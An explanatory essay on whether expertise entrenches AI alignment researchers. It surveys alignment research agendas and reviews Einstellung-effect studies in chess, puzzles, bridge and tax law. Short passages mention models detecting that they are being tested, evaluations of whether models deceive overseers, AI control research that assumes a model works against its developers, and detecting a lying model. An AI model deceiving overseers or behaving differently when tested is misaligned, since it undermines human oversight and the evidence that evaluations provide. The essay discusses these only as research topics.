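# Does expertise entrench alignment researchers in approaches that no longer fit?

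## What entrenchment means and what else can look like it

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A common definition covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), current research therefore concentrates in practice on getting systems to behave as people intended.

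Alignment researchers have trained in machine learning, mathematics, physics, philosophy and other fields, and they bring methods that have worked well for them. But a person who knows one good way to solve a problem may stop looking for others, and may keep using it after the problem has changed. No published study appears to measure whether this happens to alignment researchers. The nearest evidence comes from chess and bridge players, mathematicians and other scientists, and applying it to alignment requires a definition of entrenchment that means the same thing in every field.

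### The main families of research agenda

A research agenda is a line of alignment work with its own question, methods and account of how success would help. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, sorts the work into about 70 agendas, most of which fall into four broad families. The boundaries between agendas are loose. The reviewers explain on their *Methodology* page that what unites an agenda may be similar methods, similar aims, or merely its leaders and collaborators. They revise the categories as the field changes.

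Researchers who work on training and oversight methods change how a model behaves by changing what it learns from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones they preferred. This gets harder when people cannot judge the answers themselves. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, and one proposal is to have AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. In the related field of AI control, researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers and design safeguards that would work even if it is. The main skill in all this research is machine-learning engineering. MATS, a research fellowship for people entering the field, asks applicants to its empirical track for a solid understanding of Python, ease with the infrastructure for running models, and a sense of which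 experiments are worth running.

Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network to find out how it produces its outputs. Some try to reverse-engineer it piece by piece, while others only want a working detector for something like deception. They need the same engineering skills plus linear algebra.

Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon or would deceive its overseers. Evaluators draw on test design and statistics, and often on expert knowledge of the danger itself, for instance in biology or chemistry.

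The last family is theory. Researchers in agent foundations look for exact definitions of notions like agency, optimisation and trust that they hope will still apply to systems far more capable than today's. Other theory work isn't particularly concerned with agents. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds and conducts work that uses complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to prove that a safety procedure would succeed given enough resources. Theorists need to be able to write proofs and need some philosophical judgement. One mentor in the theory track at MATS rates a candidate's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, because a fellow who lacked the mathematics would struggle to produce proofs, and one who lacked the philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving.

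The first three families consist mostly of empirical agendas, which rely mainly on experiments with trained AI models. Theoretical agendas rely mainly on definitions, proofs and formal models of agents or learning. The categories overlap, as four of the six entries under theory in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* also appear under the empirical track. The maps may also favour what their makers know. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, written by a postdoctoral researcher, warns of a likely bias towards the areas in which its author has most experience.

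### When an approach no longer fits

An approach no longer fits when it has stopped being a good way to reach the goal the researcher uses it for. This can happen because the systems have changed. Evaluators could once assume that a model behaves much the same in a test as in ordinary use. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, even if the test hasn't changed.

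An approach can also stop fitting because evidence has undercut an assumption behind it. Machine unlearning, for example, is a set of techniques for suppressing a dangerous capability in a finished model. When anyone can download and retrain the model, unlearning helps only if the capability stays suppressed. Casper and Mindermann report that even the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

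A better method may also have appeared. Filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made one such downloadable model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied after training did. In interpretability, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to work at Anthropic in which simply steering a model's internal activity was more effective than complex methods.

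Whether an approach still fits depends on what it is used for. Unlearning might still be a sensible safeguard for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where users cannot retrain it. A single bad result seldom shows that an approach has stopped fitting, because the experiment may have been flawed.

### A test for entrenchment

Psychologists have two terms for something close to the entrenchment discussed here. The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar method that works, or seems to, keeps a person from finding a better one that they could otherwise find. Erik Dane's *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010) uses the term cognitive entrenchment for a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, the organised bodies of knowledge about a domain through which they interpret new problems.

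Stable schemas are a large part of what makes an expert quick and reliable, and they need do no harm while the problem stays the same. A charge of entrenchment against a researcher therefore has to claim more than stability. A researcher is entrenched only if:

1. a better option exists;
2. the researcher could recognise and use it; and
3. prior training is what prevents this.

"Better" means better for the researcher's own goal, given the information available at the time. If a method proved superior three years later, that alone does not show that the researchers who passed it over were entrenched.

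The requirement that the researcher could recognise and use the option separates entrenchment from lack of skill. An interpretability researcher who would need years of mathematics before contributing to agent foundations is not entrenched for staying away from it. A researcher can have the ability to recognise an option but fail to use that ability because of their training. Entrenched researchers would see the option's merit if a colleague explained it or if their usual method were unavailable, but they don't see it on their own, or they dismiss it without a fair trial. They lack expert flexibility, the ability to adopt a new method, or alter an old one, when the problem requires it.

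The hardest part to establish is that prior training is what keeps a researcher from changing approach. This requires knowing what the same person would have done with the same goals, pay and information but without that training. Laboratory experiments can approximate this comparison with a control group, but nobody can rerun a researcher's career. Showing that training influenced the choice is not enough, because nearly every opinion a scientist holds owes something to where they studied, and training supplies good reasons, such as a statistician's justified distrust of small samples, as well as blind spots.

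### Four other explanations

If people trained in a method keep using it when something better seems to be available, four things besides entrenchment could explain why.

Selection means that people with a given training enter, stay in or get funded for certain agendas, even if nobody's thinking has become rigid. Much of this sorting happens at entry. MATS accepts only about 4–7% of applicants and looks for research experience or competence relevant to their chosen stream, and strong candidates for its theory track have come from fields such as mathematics, theoretical physics and formal philosophy. Training and agenda would therefore be linked from the first day, before anyone had time to become entrenched. But the filter is far from absolute, since MATS's call for early 2027 welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience.

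Incentives are the funding, jobs and publications that reward some work and not other work. MATS fellows have to produce something like a paper or a software tool by the end of a roughly ten-week programme, which probably favours methods they already know well. MATS also tells empirical applicants that they should be able to explain how their work reduces risk, not just whether it will lead to a publication. Accusations of streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is tractable and not because it matters most, often rest on a suspicion about incentives. Outsiders may overestimate how common streetlighting is, though. The Arb reviewers concede that they mostly capture problems on which one can already write a paper, so they tend to miss less publishable work.

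Funding can also make researchers look more flexible than they are. UK AISI reports that the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with other backers, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The organisers deliberately chose areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. A complexity theorist who takes up alignment because of such a grant has changed direction, but that is little evidence of how easily they change their mind.

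Comparative advantage is a good reason to keep using a familiar method. A researcher who knows that a newer method is better in general may still contribute more with the old one because they are more productive with it, particularly if plenty of colleagues can use the new one. This holds only if the old method still produces useful results. Comparative advantage can also be a reason to switch. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which set out a change of direction for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, included choosing problems by comparative advantage as part of the new plan.

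Honest disagreement about which problem matters can also look like entrenchment. MATS describes its empirical track as one where progress comes from hands-on work with real models, and its theory track as one for people who think experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems. Two researchers could know the same results and still disagree, because the systems that would settle the question do not exist yet. They may also disagree about how to choose a problem. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

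Several of these can be true of one person at once. Training can contribute to each of them, since it affects what a researcher is quick at, which jobs they get and which problems they consider serious. Training entrenches a researcher only when it keeps them from an option they would otherwise have taken.

### An invented case

Mira, a hypothetical interpretability researcher, has spent four years on sparse coding, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. She wants to detect when a model is lying. Her group compares her features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that a colleague trained directly on the network's activity, using examples labeled "honest" and "lying". At the same rate of false alarms, the probe catches 90% of the lies in the test set and Mira's features catch 70%. The probe took an afternoon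 to build. Mira reports the result fairly and then spends another year improving the features.

All five explanations are compatible with this. Asking Mira for her reasons will not settle which is right, because a researcher whose training had narrowed her view could sincerely cite comparative advantage or the importance of her problem. It is more useful to see what she does when one circumstance changes and the rest stay the same.

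Suppose a colleague gives her a new detection task with labelled examples, and she has nothing to gain or lose from her choice of method. If she starts with sparse coding, never tries a probe, and immediately agrees that a probe was the better choice when someone shows her one, entrenchment looks likely. It looks even more likely if newcomers to the team, who share her goal and rewards but lack her four years of experience, try a probe first.

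Those newcomers can also help test for selection. If recruits in their first week favour sparse coding as strongly as Mira does, her four years of practice can hardly be the cause, and the team is probably attracting people who already like taking networks apart. It would also help to find the people who left. Colleagues with the same training may have switched to probes after the result and moved elsewhere, in which case looking only at the remaining team would exaggerate how stubborn the training makes people.

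Her contract can show whether she has an incentive to keep using sparse coding. Her grant may commit her to that method by name and have twelve months left. If the funder lets her redirect the money and she drops the method within weeks, she was using it because of the grant.

A record of what the group gets from a month of Mira's time on each method could support the comparative advantage explanation. Perhaps three colleagues can build probes, but only Mira can find the mislabelled examples that improve everyone's probes. The explanation is weaker if she is just as useful working on probes, and it fails if her extra productivity consists of papers that don't bring anyone closer to catching a lying model.

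Finally, Mira may think that the probe won on the wrong problem. A probe needs labelled examples, and she worries about kinds of lie that nobody has thought to label. If she wrote this down before the comparison and uses probes herself wherever labels exist, that would be strong evidence of honest disagreement. She could also name a test that would make her stop if she failed it. For example, her colleagues could train a model to deceive in a way they keep from her, and give her six months to find the deception with her features. If she fails and stops, her persistence rested on a view about the problem, which she gave up when the evidence went against it. If she fails and finds a reason why the test did not count, entrenchment becomes more likely, though her reason might be a good one, or she might be continuing because the grant still has months to run.

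## Experiments in which a familiar solution hides a better one

We can't observe how Mira's career would have gone without her four years of sparse coding, but psychologists can run a similar comparison on a small scale. They teach one group a method that another group never learns, or they alter a problem slightly so that the usual method stops working. If people then find a good solution they had missed before, the usual method probably kept them from seeing it. Most of these experiments use arithmetic puzzles or chess, where it is clear which of two solutions is shorter.

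### Luchins's water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment in 1942. He asked people to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars of known size. The jars have no markings, so the only way to measure is to fill a jar to the brim or pour from one jar until another is full.

Luchins's participants began with five problems that could all be solved with the same rule. For example, suppose jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. Filling B gives 127, pouring from B to fill A leaves 106, and filling C from B twice leaves 100. The rule is B − A − 2C.

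Participants then got problems that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the rule still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but subtracting the third jar from the first gives the same answer in one step (23 − 3 = 20). *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of participants missed the shorter method.

That alone doesn't show much, because someone whose rule keeps giving right answers has little reason to look for another. So Luchins also set a problem the rule cannot solve. A teaching page, *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*, lists jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25. The old rule gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, while A − C gives 25. On this type of problem, 64% of participants failed, compared with 5% of a control group who had skipped the five practice problems. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić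 and McLeod, 2014) reports that people who had got used to the longer method gave up and said the problem was impossible.

The subtraction was easy for almost everyone who came to it fresh, so the practice must have caused most of the failures.

How often people fail depends heavily on how much they have practised. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave each of 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of those with no practice, 76% used the shortcut on both of the first two problems that allowed it. After one practice problem 22% did, and after 40 only 7% did. The students did much better on the problem that the old rule cannot solve. All of them solved it after five or ten practice problems, 75% after 20, and 43% after 40. Luchins's failure rate of 64% after five problems is therefore not universal. Crooks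 and McNeil's percentages are also rough, because their groups averaged fewer than 14 students.

Practice did make the students faster. Those given 40 practice problems solved the last one in 18 seconds, while those given five took 41 seconds on their last. Some psychologists expect flexibility to recover eventually, because people have more attention free to notice alternatives once a method becomes automatic. Crooks and McNeil saw no recovery within 40 problems. Flexibility might still recover after several thousand, but jar puzzles are poorly suited to testing that.

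### Saariluoma's chess players

A few practice problems don't make anyone an expert, so in 1990 Pertti Saariluoma tested experts in their own field, using chess. He chose smothered mate, a manoeuvre young players learn early, in which the attacker gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square and then delivers mate with a knight.

In one experiment, 12 chess players solved four positions by smothered mate and then met a fifth that allowed both smothered mate and two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 missed both shorter wins. Half of the players then practised one of the shorter wins, and the other half practised the other. When the fifth position came back, each group played the win it had just practised and overlooked the other shorter one. Practice had stopped them fixing on smothered mate, but mostly because they now fixed on the new method. The strongest players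 were the exceptions. One master had seen past smothered mate at the first attempt, and the only grandmaster saw both shorter wins.

Another experiment compared two matched groups of six players. One group saw positions that contained a familiar win and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar win 67% of the time and the better one only 11% of the time. The other group saw almost the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar win no longer worked. They found the better solution 69% of the time, so players at this level were evidently able to find it.

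Bilalić and colleagues, who describe both experiments, point out several weaknesses. Saariluoma told the players in the smothered-mate experiment to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which encouraged them to settle for the first one they saw. He did not later check whether the players who had missed a shorter win could find it once smothered mate was gone, so some may not have known it. Most of his players were also fairly weak by expert standards.

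### One position in two versions

In their own experiments, Bilalić and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical chess positions. In the two-solution version of their main position, White can force smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three. In the one-solution version, a black bishop stands on a different square and guards a square that White's knight needs, so smothered mate fails but the three-move mate still works.

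In Experiment 1, 34 strong players saw the two-solution version. The experimenters told them to look for the shortest way to win, gave them unlimited time and asked them to think aloud. Anyone who missed the three-move mate then saw the one-solution version. The experimenters also showed 24 weaker players only the one-solution version, to measure how hard the three-move mate was to find on its own.

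Chess ratings measure the gap in skill between these players. The ratings have an average of 1500 points and a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, of 200, so a candidate master rated around 2100 is three SDs above the average rated player.

| Players | SDs above average | Number of players | Found the three-move mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
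|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

None of the 11 candidate masters found the shorter mate while smothered mate was also possible, but all 11 found it once a single bishop had moved. This meets the conditions for entrenchment unusually well, because a better option existed, the players could recognise and use it, and a manoeuvre they had learned in training kept them from finding it.

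Bilalić and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by comparing stronger players who had the distraction with weaker players who didn't. International masters scored 50% with smothered mate available, while class A players, who are three SDs weaker, scored 63% with it removed. Masters scored 18% with the distraction, close to the 13% that class B players, also three SDs weaker, scored without it. Candidate masters scored zero with it, as did average players without it. From this, the researchers claim that the familiar solution reduced the experts' problem-solving to the level of players three SDs weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game.

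The comparison covers only this position, not the experts' chess in general, and it rests on very few players. The 13% is one class B player out of eight, and the 18% is two masters out of 11. Two groups that both score zero will look equal even if they differ greatly in skill. The 100% is six grandmasters out of six, which is also weaker evidence than it may appear. In the study's regression, which pools the results of all the experts, an average grandmaster has an estimated 64% chance of finding the shorter mate.

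### More ordinary positions

Experiment 2 gives the result firmer support by replicating it with 36 other experts and different positions. The players had up to five minutes to find the best move in each of five positions. One position was so easy that everyone solved it. On the other four, grandmasters and international masters together found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Everyone who missed a better move found it in the one-solution version. The weaker players, who saw only the one-solution versions of those four positions, scored 91%, 66% and 47%, so the gap of about three SDs appeared again.

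The supposedly unfamiliar moves may have been familiar to the strongest players, who saw the better move straight away in half of all cases, compared with 9% for candidate masters. But stronger players also did better when they did not see the move at once. Bilalić and colleagues counted only those cases on three of the positions. Grandmasters and international masters went on to find the better move 11 times out of 12, masters 13 out of 24, and candidate masters 11 out of 32.

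The position that every expert solved shows that a familiar answer gets in the way only when the problem is hard enough for the person solving it. Fewer than half of the average players found the better move in that position while the familiar one was available, although all of them found it afterwards in the version with only one solution.

### A plan rejected once too often

In Experiments 1 and 2 the players held on to something that worked. Experiment 3 looked at the opposite mistake, in which experts keep rejecting an idea after the reason for rejecting it has gone. All 12 players specialised in the opening that the positions came from. In one position a well-known plan for Black, which starts with a pawn advance, was correct. In the next, White's bishop stood on a different square and the plan was bad. All 12 players got both positions right. In the final position the bishop was still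 on the square that had ruled the plan out, but one of White's knights had also moved, which made the plan good again.

Four of the five grandmasters found the solution, but none of the four masters or three candidate masters did. Most of the players mentioned the right plan and dismissed it. The best players were dissatisfied with the other plans too, and went back to the right one for a closer look.

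Researchers can easily do something similar. A group may drop a method because the models of the day are too weak for it, then keep rejecting it after models have improved. But Experiment 3 is weaker evidence than the others. No comparison group saw the final position without first rejecting the plan, so the position may just have been very hard. Bilalić and colleagues also think the grandmasters' better judgement of the position helped them, so the experiment did not test open-mindedness alone.

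### How badly experts predict the effect

Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 other experts (average rating 2231) both solutions to the position from Experiment 1 and asked what share of players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts predicted 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One expert remarked, "You will have to find a harder problem than this." For Experiment 2, the same experts predicted 97%, 89% and 73%, and the actual figures were 92%, 69% and 35%.

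Some of this error probably comes from hindsight. The 12 had just seen the answer, and an answer looks easier to people who already know it. Critics of a research programme are often in the same position, since they tend to wait until someone else has pointed something out before judging that its members should have noticed it.

People caught by the effect don't notice it either. When Bilalić and McLeod told players that the three-move mate had also been available on the earlier board, one player insisted that it must have been a different problem. So asking researchers whether their training has narrowed their view probably won't reveal much, and their colleagues may also be too optimistic about them.

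### Where the players looked

All the players in Experiment 1 spotted smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The grandmasters found the shorter solution after a median of 7 seconds. Those who missed it searched for 8 or 9 seconds before settling on smothered mate, so the successful players had not simply searched for longer.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded chess players' eye movements in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the parts of the board relevant to the one they had already found. The same team's 2010 review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes two comparable groups of candidate masters. In the group that saw the two-solution position, nobody found the shorter mate. Throughout their search, they looked often at the squares that matter for smothered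 mate and seldom at those that matter for the shorter one. The other group saw only the one-solution position, where the shorter mate was the only answer, and all of them found it. They divided their attention about equally at first, then shifted to the squares that matter for the shorter mate shortly before announcing the answer.

On this account, recognising a position brings to mind a schema, which then guides what the player looks at next. The player mostly takes in information that fits the schema, and so becomes more confident that it was the right one. The schema can keep influencing players even when the familiar solution is no longer available. Players who had failed on the two-solution position took 78 seconds to solve the one-solution position, while players who had never seen the earlier position took 37.

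Those times also suggest that players who already have a forced win simply stop searching too early. If candidate masters need about 37 seconds to find the mate with nothing to distract them, many would miss it in 8 seconds wherever they looked. Players with a forced win also look in the wrong places while they search. None of these chess experiments made players keep searching for a fixed time, so it is hard to say how much each problem contributes to their missing the mate.

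Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye tracking with 17 experts and 17 novices, who were unrated but active club players. In one position, a familiar-looking move in a corner was good, but the best move was elsewhere on the board. Eight of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar move and kept looking at that corner for the whole trial. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from the corner.

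The researchers warn that looking at the familiar area does not always mean a player is stuck on it. Some of the successful experts kept glancing back at the corner, apparently to work out how the better move would affect the pieces there.

In three other positions, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices didn't either. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players have a reason to look for another move when the familiar one clearly fails, but not when it merely falls short of the best. Players have to be able to see the failure, though. In one position from Bilalić and colleagues' Experiment 2, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet both the strongest group and the candidate masters did worse on that position than on any of the other three, and the masters did no better on it.

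This may be the most useful result for alignment. A safeguard that fails after a few hundred steps of retraining is like the blunder, because anyone who runs the test can see the problem. A method that produces moderately good results and a steady flow of papers is more like the five-move mate. If entrenchment exists among alignment researchers, it should be most common around methods that work fairly well.

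*Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* (Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa, 2022) offers evidence on when attention starts to narrow, using a longer version of the jar puzzle. The researchers trained students to solve five-jar problems with a rule that used the middle jar and the two on the right. They then gave them 50 problems that could also be solved with a shortcut using the middle jar and one on the left. About two-thirds of the 46 students in the main analysis eventually found the shortcut, although the old rule worked on all 50 problems.

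At the start of training, the students who would later find the shortcut looked at the left-hand jars about as much as the others did (14% of the time, compared with 16%). In the two problems just before the discovery, when everyone was still using the old rule and didn't need those jars, the eventual finders looked at them 11–12% of the time and the others about 3%. This doesn't prove that the wider attention led to the discovery, because both could result from something else, such as boredom with the rule. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups at the start.

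### How memory might produce the effect

Several theories describe how practice changes memory, and each can explain why the familiar solution comes to mind first. Template theory, which Fernand Gobet developed with Herbert Simon, holds that experts store thousands of chunks, which in chess are familiar groups of pieces. Some chunks grow into templates, larger patterns with slots for details that vary. A common pattern such as smothered mate is part of many chunks, so many positions will remind experts of it.

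John Anderson's ACT-R describes skills as productions, rules of the form "in this situation, do that". A production gets stronger each time it succeeds, and the strongest one that fits the situation fires. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, every past encounter leaves a separate trace in memory. When a new problem appears, these traces race against a slower general method, and a solution with more traces is more likely to win.

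The theories also agree that stronger players escape the familiar solution because they have met the rarer one often enough, or stored it precisely enough, for it to come to mind during the few seconds in which they double-check. They differ over Experiment 2, in which the best players often saw the rarer solution first. This should seldom happen if the most-used production or the largest set of traces usually determines which solution a player sees first. Bilalić and colleagues favour template theory because it can explain the result: a small detail of the position may point an expert directly to the unusual solution.

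The argument is suggestive at best. Gobet was judging his own theory, and the team accepts that the rival theories could explain the result with some changes. They also had no direct measure of how familiar each solution was to each player, and a move that is rare for a candidate master may be routine for a grandmaster.

All three theories imply that experience with the alternative matters more than general open-mindedness. Mira would be more likely to think of a linear probe if she had trained dozens of them on different problems, but a lecture on keeping an open mind might do little for her.

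### Weaker players did not do better

Bilalić and colleagues found that weaker chess players were worse than stronger ones at finding the better solution. They tried the two-solution position from Experiment 1 on several players below candidate master, and all of them failed. On the harder two-solution positions from Experiment 2, such players did far worse than the candidate masters. People sometimes cite these experiments as evidence of the opposite, that novices see what experts miss. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026), for example, says the chess studies showed that experts reused a familiar pattern and overlooked a better solution, "whereas less experienced players" found it.

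Class A players scored 63% and masters 18%, which is easy to misread as a direct comparison, but the class A players were working on the version without smothered mate. The figures show how much the familiar solution hurt the masters' performance. They don't show which group would do better on the same board. Sheridan and Reingold's result needs similar care, because equal numbers of experts and novices were misled by the familiar move, but the experts were better overall at finding the best one.

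In chess problems with both a familiar solution and a better one, more skilled players were more flexible. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." Kilov's broader claim that expertise is brittle also rests on studies of bridge players and accountants facing changed rules, but those studies raise separate questions.

This conclusion goes further than the data. Nobody trained a random group of candidate masters up to grandmaster level and tested them again. Perhaps the players who become grandmasters were flexible from the start, which would be selection rather than an effect of training.

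The chess results also seem to clash with Crooks and McNeil's finding that more practice made students less flexible. The most likely explanation is that the students used one rule up to 40 times in a row, whereas a grandmaster has seen a huge variety of positions, including many in which the obvious move was wrong. If so, years of experience are a poor guide to how entrenched someone is. An alignment researcher who has spent ten years applying one technique may resemble the students more than the grandmaster.

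Chess players also learn quickly from the results of their games whether they were right. Alignment researchers often can't tell for years whether an approach was good, and they have no ratings. So even a very experienced researcher may lack the kind of expertise that protected the grandmasters.

### From chess to medicine and research

The evidence outside chess is much looser. The nearest medical parallel comes from radiology, where experts who have found one abnormality on an image tend to miss others, an effect called satisfaction of search. Bilalić and McLeod add that radiologists see the missed signs right away when they appear alone, which closely resembles the comparison between the two chess positions. But Sheridan and Reingold note that the effect's causes are controversial, and offer biased attention as only one possibility. A radiologist might also stop searching because one finding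 seems enough to explain the patient's illness.

Other cases in medicine are harder to interpret. A doctor who takes over a patient may accept the previous doctor's diagnosis and overlook signs that contradict it. That could be the Einstellung effect, but it could equally be deference to a colleague or lack of time. Bilalić and McLeod treat this and several other biases, including those of jurors and job interviewers, as variations of the same effect. Four years earlier, Bilalić and colleagues had said only that they hoped future work would establish a shared mechanism, and that more cautious position fits the evidence better.

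In a 2000 study that Bilalić and colleagues discuss, experienced bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how the same fire would spread, depending on the context in which the problem appeared. One senior expert correctly solved the problem that confused all the others. This resembles the difference between grandmasters and candidate masters, but the comparison relies on a single person.

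A chess player has no reason to want the five-move mate to be the shortest, but when scientists hold on to a theory, motives are harder to rule out. Bilalić and McLeod cite Stephen Jay Gould's account of Paul Broca, a nineteenth-century French neurologist who compared brain sizes in the belief that they reflected intelligence. When French brains turned out smaller than German ones, Broca explained the gap by body size. He made no such correction when women's brains turned out smaller than men's. He clearly knew the better method, but he found some conclusions easier to accept than others.

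Alignment research differs from the chess experiments in other ways too. The players worked alone for a few minutes, while researchers have months, and colleagues who may suggest something else. That should make it easier to escape a familiar idea, unless the colleagues all had the same training. Also, everyone can verify that a three-move solution in chess is shorter than a five-move one, whereas alignment researchers with the same evidence may disagree about which method is better.

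The experiments also cover only part of what people mean when they call a researcher entrenched, because they show experts failing to think of a better solution, not rejecting one they already know about. They bear on whether Mira would have thought of trying a probe, but much less on why she continued with sparse coding for another year after her colleague's probe had beaten it.

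## Experiments in which the task changes under the expert

The chess players in those experiments were tested on the same game they had trained for. Many alignment researchers trained on a related problem, such as making a model more accurate or proving theorems, and then moved to one that looks similar but may follow different rules. Their situation is closer to a second group of experiments, in which psychologists changed a task, or set one that only resembled the expert's usual work, and compared how people with more and less experience coped.

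### Dane's theory

The usual explanation for why experts would struggle with such changes is Dane's theory of cognitive entrenchment. As *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) summarises it, people's schemas become larger, more detailed, more accurate and more interconnected as they learn a field. Constant use also makes the schemas more stable, so experts settle on what they see as the best way to solve a problem. The interconnection might add to this stability, since revising one belief may mean revising many others.

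Dane proposes that expertise entrenches people less when their task environment changes and when they pay attention to matters outside their domain. A changing environment presumably helps because experts who keep meeting cases their schemas can't handle have to keep revising those schemas. Two people with equal experience could therefore differ a lot in how entrenched they are.

Dane's article draws these proposals from earlier research and reports no experiment of its own, but people sometimes cite it as if it did. For instance, an online note titled *Cognitive entrenchment* credits Dane with demonstrating that experts often do worse than novices on creative tasks in their own field.

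According to Trinh, by 2019 nobody had tested either proposal or measured cognitive entrenchment in organisations. Trinh's own study, of a small sample of healthcare professionals, tested a different explanation, closer to an incentive than to a rigid schema. In this explanation, experts feel pressure to look competent and so avoid anything they might fail at. This wish to prove themselves partly accounted for the link between expertise and inflexibility, and it was most harmful among experts who scored low on humility.

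*A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* (Phan and Ngu, 2021), which also presents no new data, argues that stable schemas save mental effort and that people may sensibly choose to keep them, an argument that resembles comparative advantage.

Dane's first proposal would be hard to test. Researchers could compare equally experienced people in fast-changing and slow-changing fields, but flexible people may prefer the fast-changing ones. If Dane is right, alignment should be less prone to entrenchment than most fields, because the systems it studies change within months. Researchers who apply the same technique to each new model would be less protected, since their own task hardly changes.

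### New rules for bridge players and accountants

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, while others affected its deeper structure. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) mentions a change to the bidding, in which players compete to decide how many tricks they will have to win. As Bilalić and colleagues describe the results, experts had more trouble than novices with the deep changes and less trouble with the changes in appearance. The experts still played the modified game better than the novices.

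People who cite this study often leave out that last result. In an invented example, a deep change lowers experts' scores from 90 points to 70 and novices' scores from 40 to 35. The experts lose four times as many points, but an expert is still the better partner for the new game.

A larger loss also doesn't prove that old habits got in the way, because novices who never mastered the deeper strategy had little to lose when it stopped working. Better evidence would be that experts, more often than novices, made choices that were right under the old rules but wrong under the new ones.

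In *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991) looked for that kind of interference in tax law. They gave introductory tax students and experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms a decided court case, followed by a new problem. For some participants, the case was a useful precedent. According to Wiley, the new information concerned a law that disallowed certain standard business deductions, so the practitioners' usual answer would have been wrong.

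In the first experiment, people made only limited use of the precedent, and practitioners did no worse than students. In the other two, the researchers tried to help by encouraging people to think about the case in a way that suited the later problem, or by giving them several precedents. This helped the students, but the practitioners used the precedents less. On closer analysis, this drop occurred only among the more experienced practitioners. The help seems to have reminded them of a well-practised rule, which interfered with the new information.

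Marchant and colleagues did not expect this result and explained it only after seeing the data, so it needs more support than a predicted result would. It is still some of the most relevant evidence here, because the practitioners were working in their own field. It also suggests that explaining an exception to experts can backfire if the explanation mainly reminds them of the rule.

Bilalić and colleagues point to a more dangerous version of the same problem, which the psychologist James Reason described in his 1990 work on accidents. Experienced operators, such as controllers in nuclear power stations, kept to their routines after a malfunction had made those routines wrong. We can't tell from accident records how often experience makes people inflexible, because the records leave out the emergencies in which experience prevented an accident.

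### Word puzzles that mislead baseball fans

Jennifer Wiley tested whether knowledge of a subject can make people worse at puzzles that only seem to be about it. Each puzzle consists of three words, and the solver has to find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

Some of Wiley's puzzles began with a word that also appears in a baseball term. For "plate", "broken" and "rest", the answer is "home", as in "home plate". She then changed the last word to make a misleading version. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but a baseball fan is likely to think of "home" first. The words appeared one at a time, and "broken home" is also a phrase, so "home" could seem right for several seconds before "shot" ruled it out.

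The first experiment in Wiley (1997), *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, split 24 students into two equal groups by their score on a baseball test. Both groups solved 50% of the puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball. On the misleading puzzles, the students who knew less about baseball solved 40%, while those who knew more solved only 15%. The students who knew more also gave more wrong answers related to baseball (on 31% of misleading puzzles, compared with 11%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Knowing more baseball didn't help even when the baseball answer was correct, with the groups solving 38% and 40% of those puzzles.

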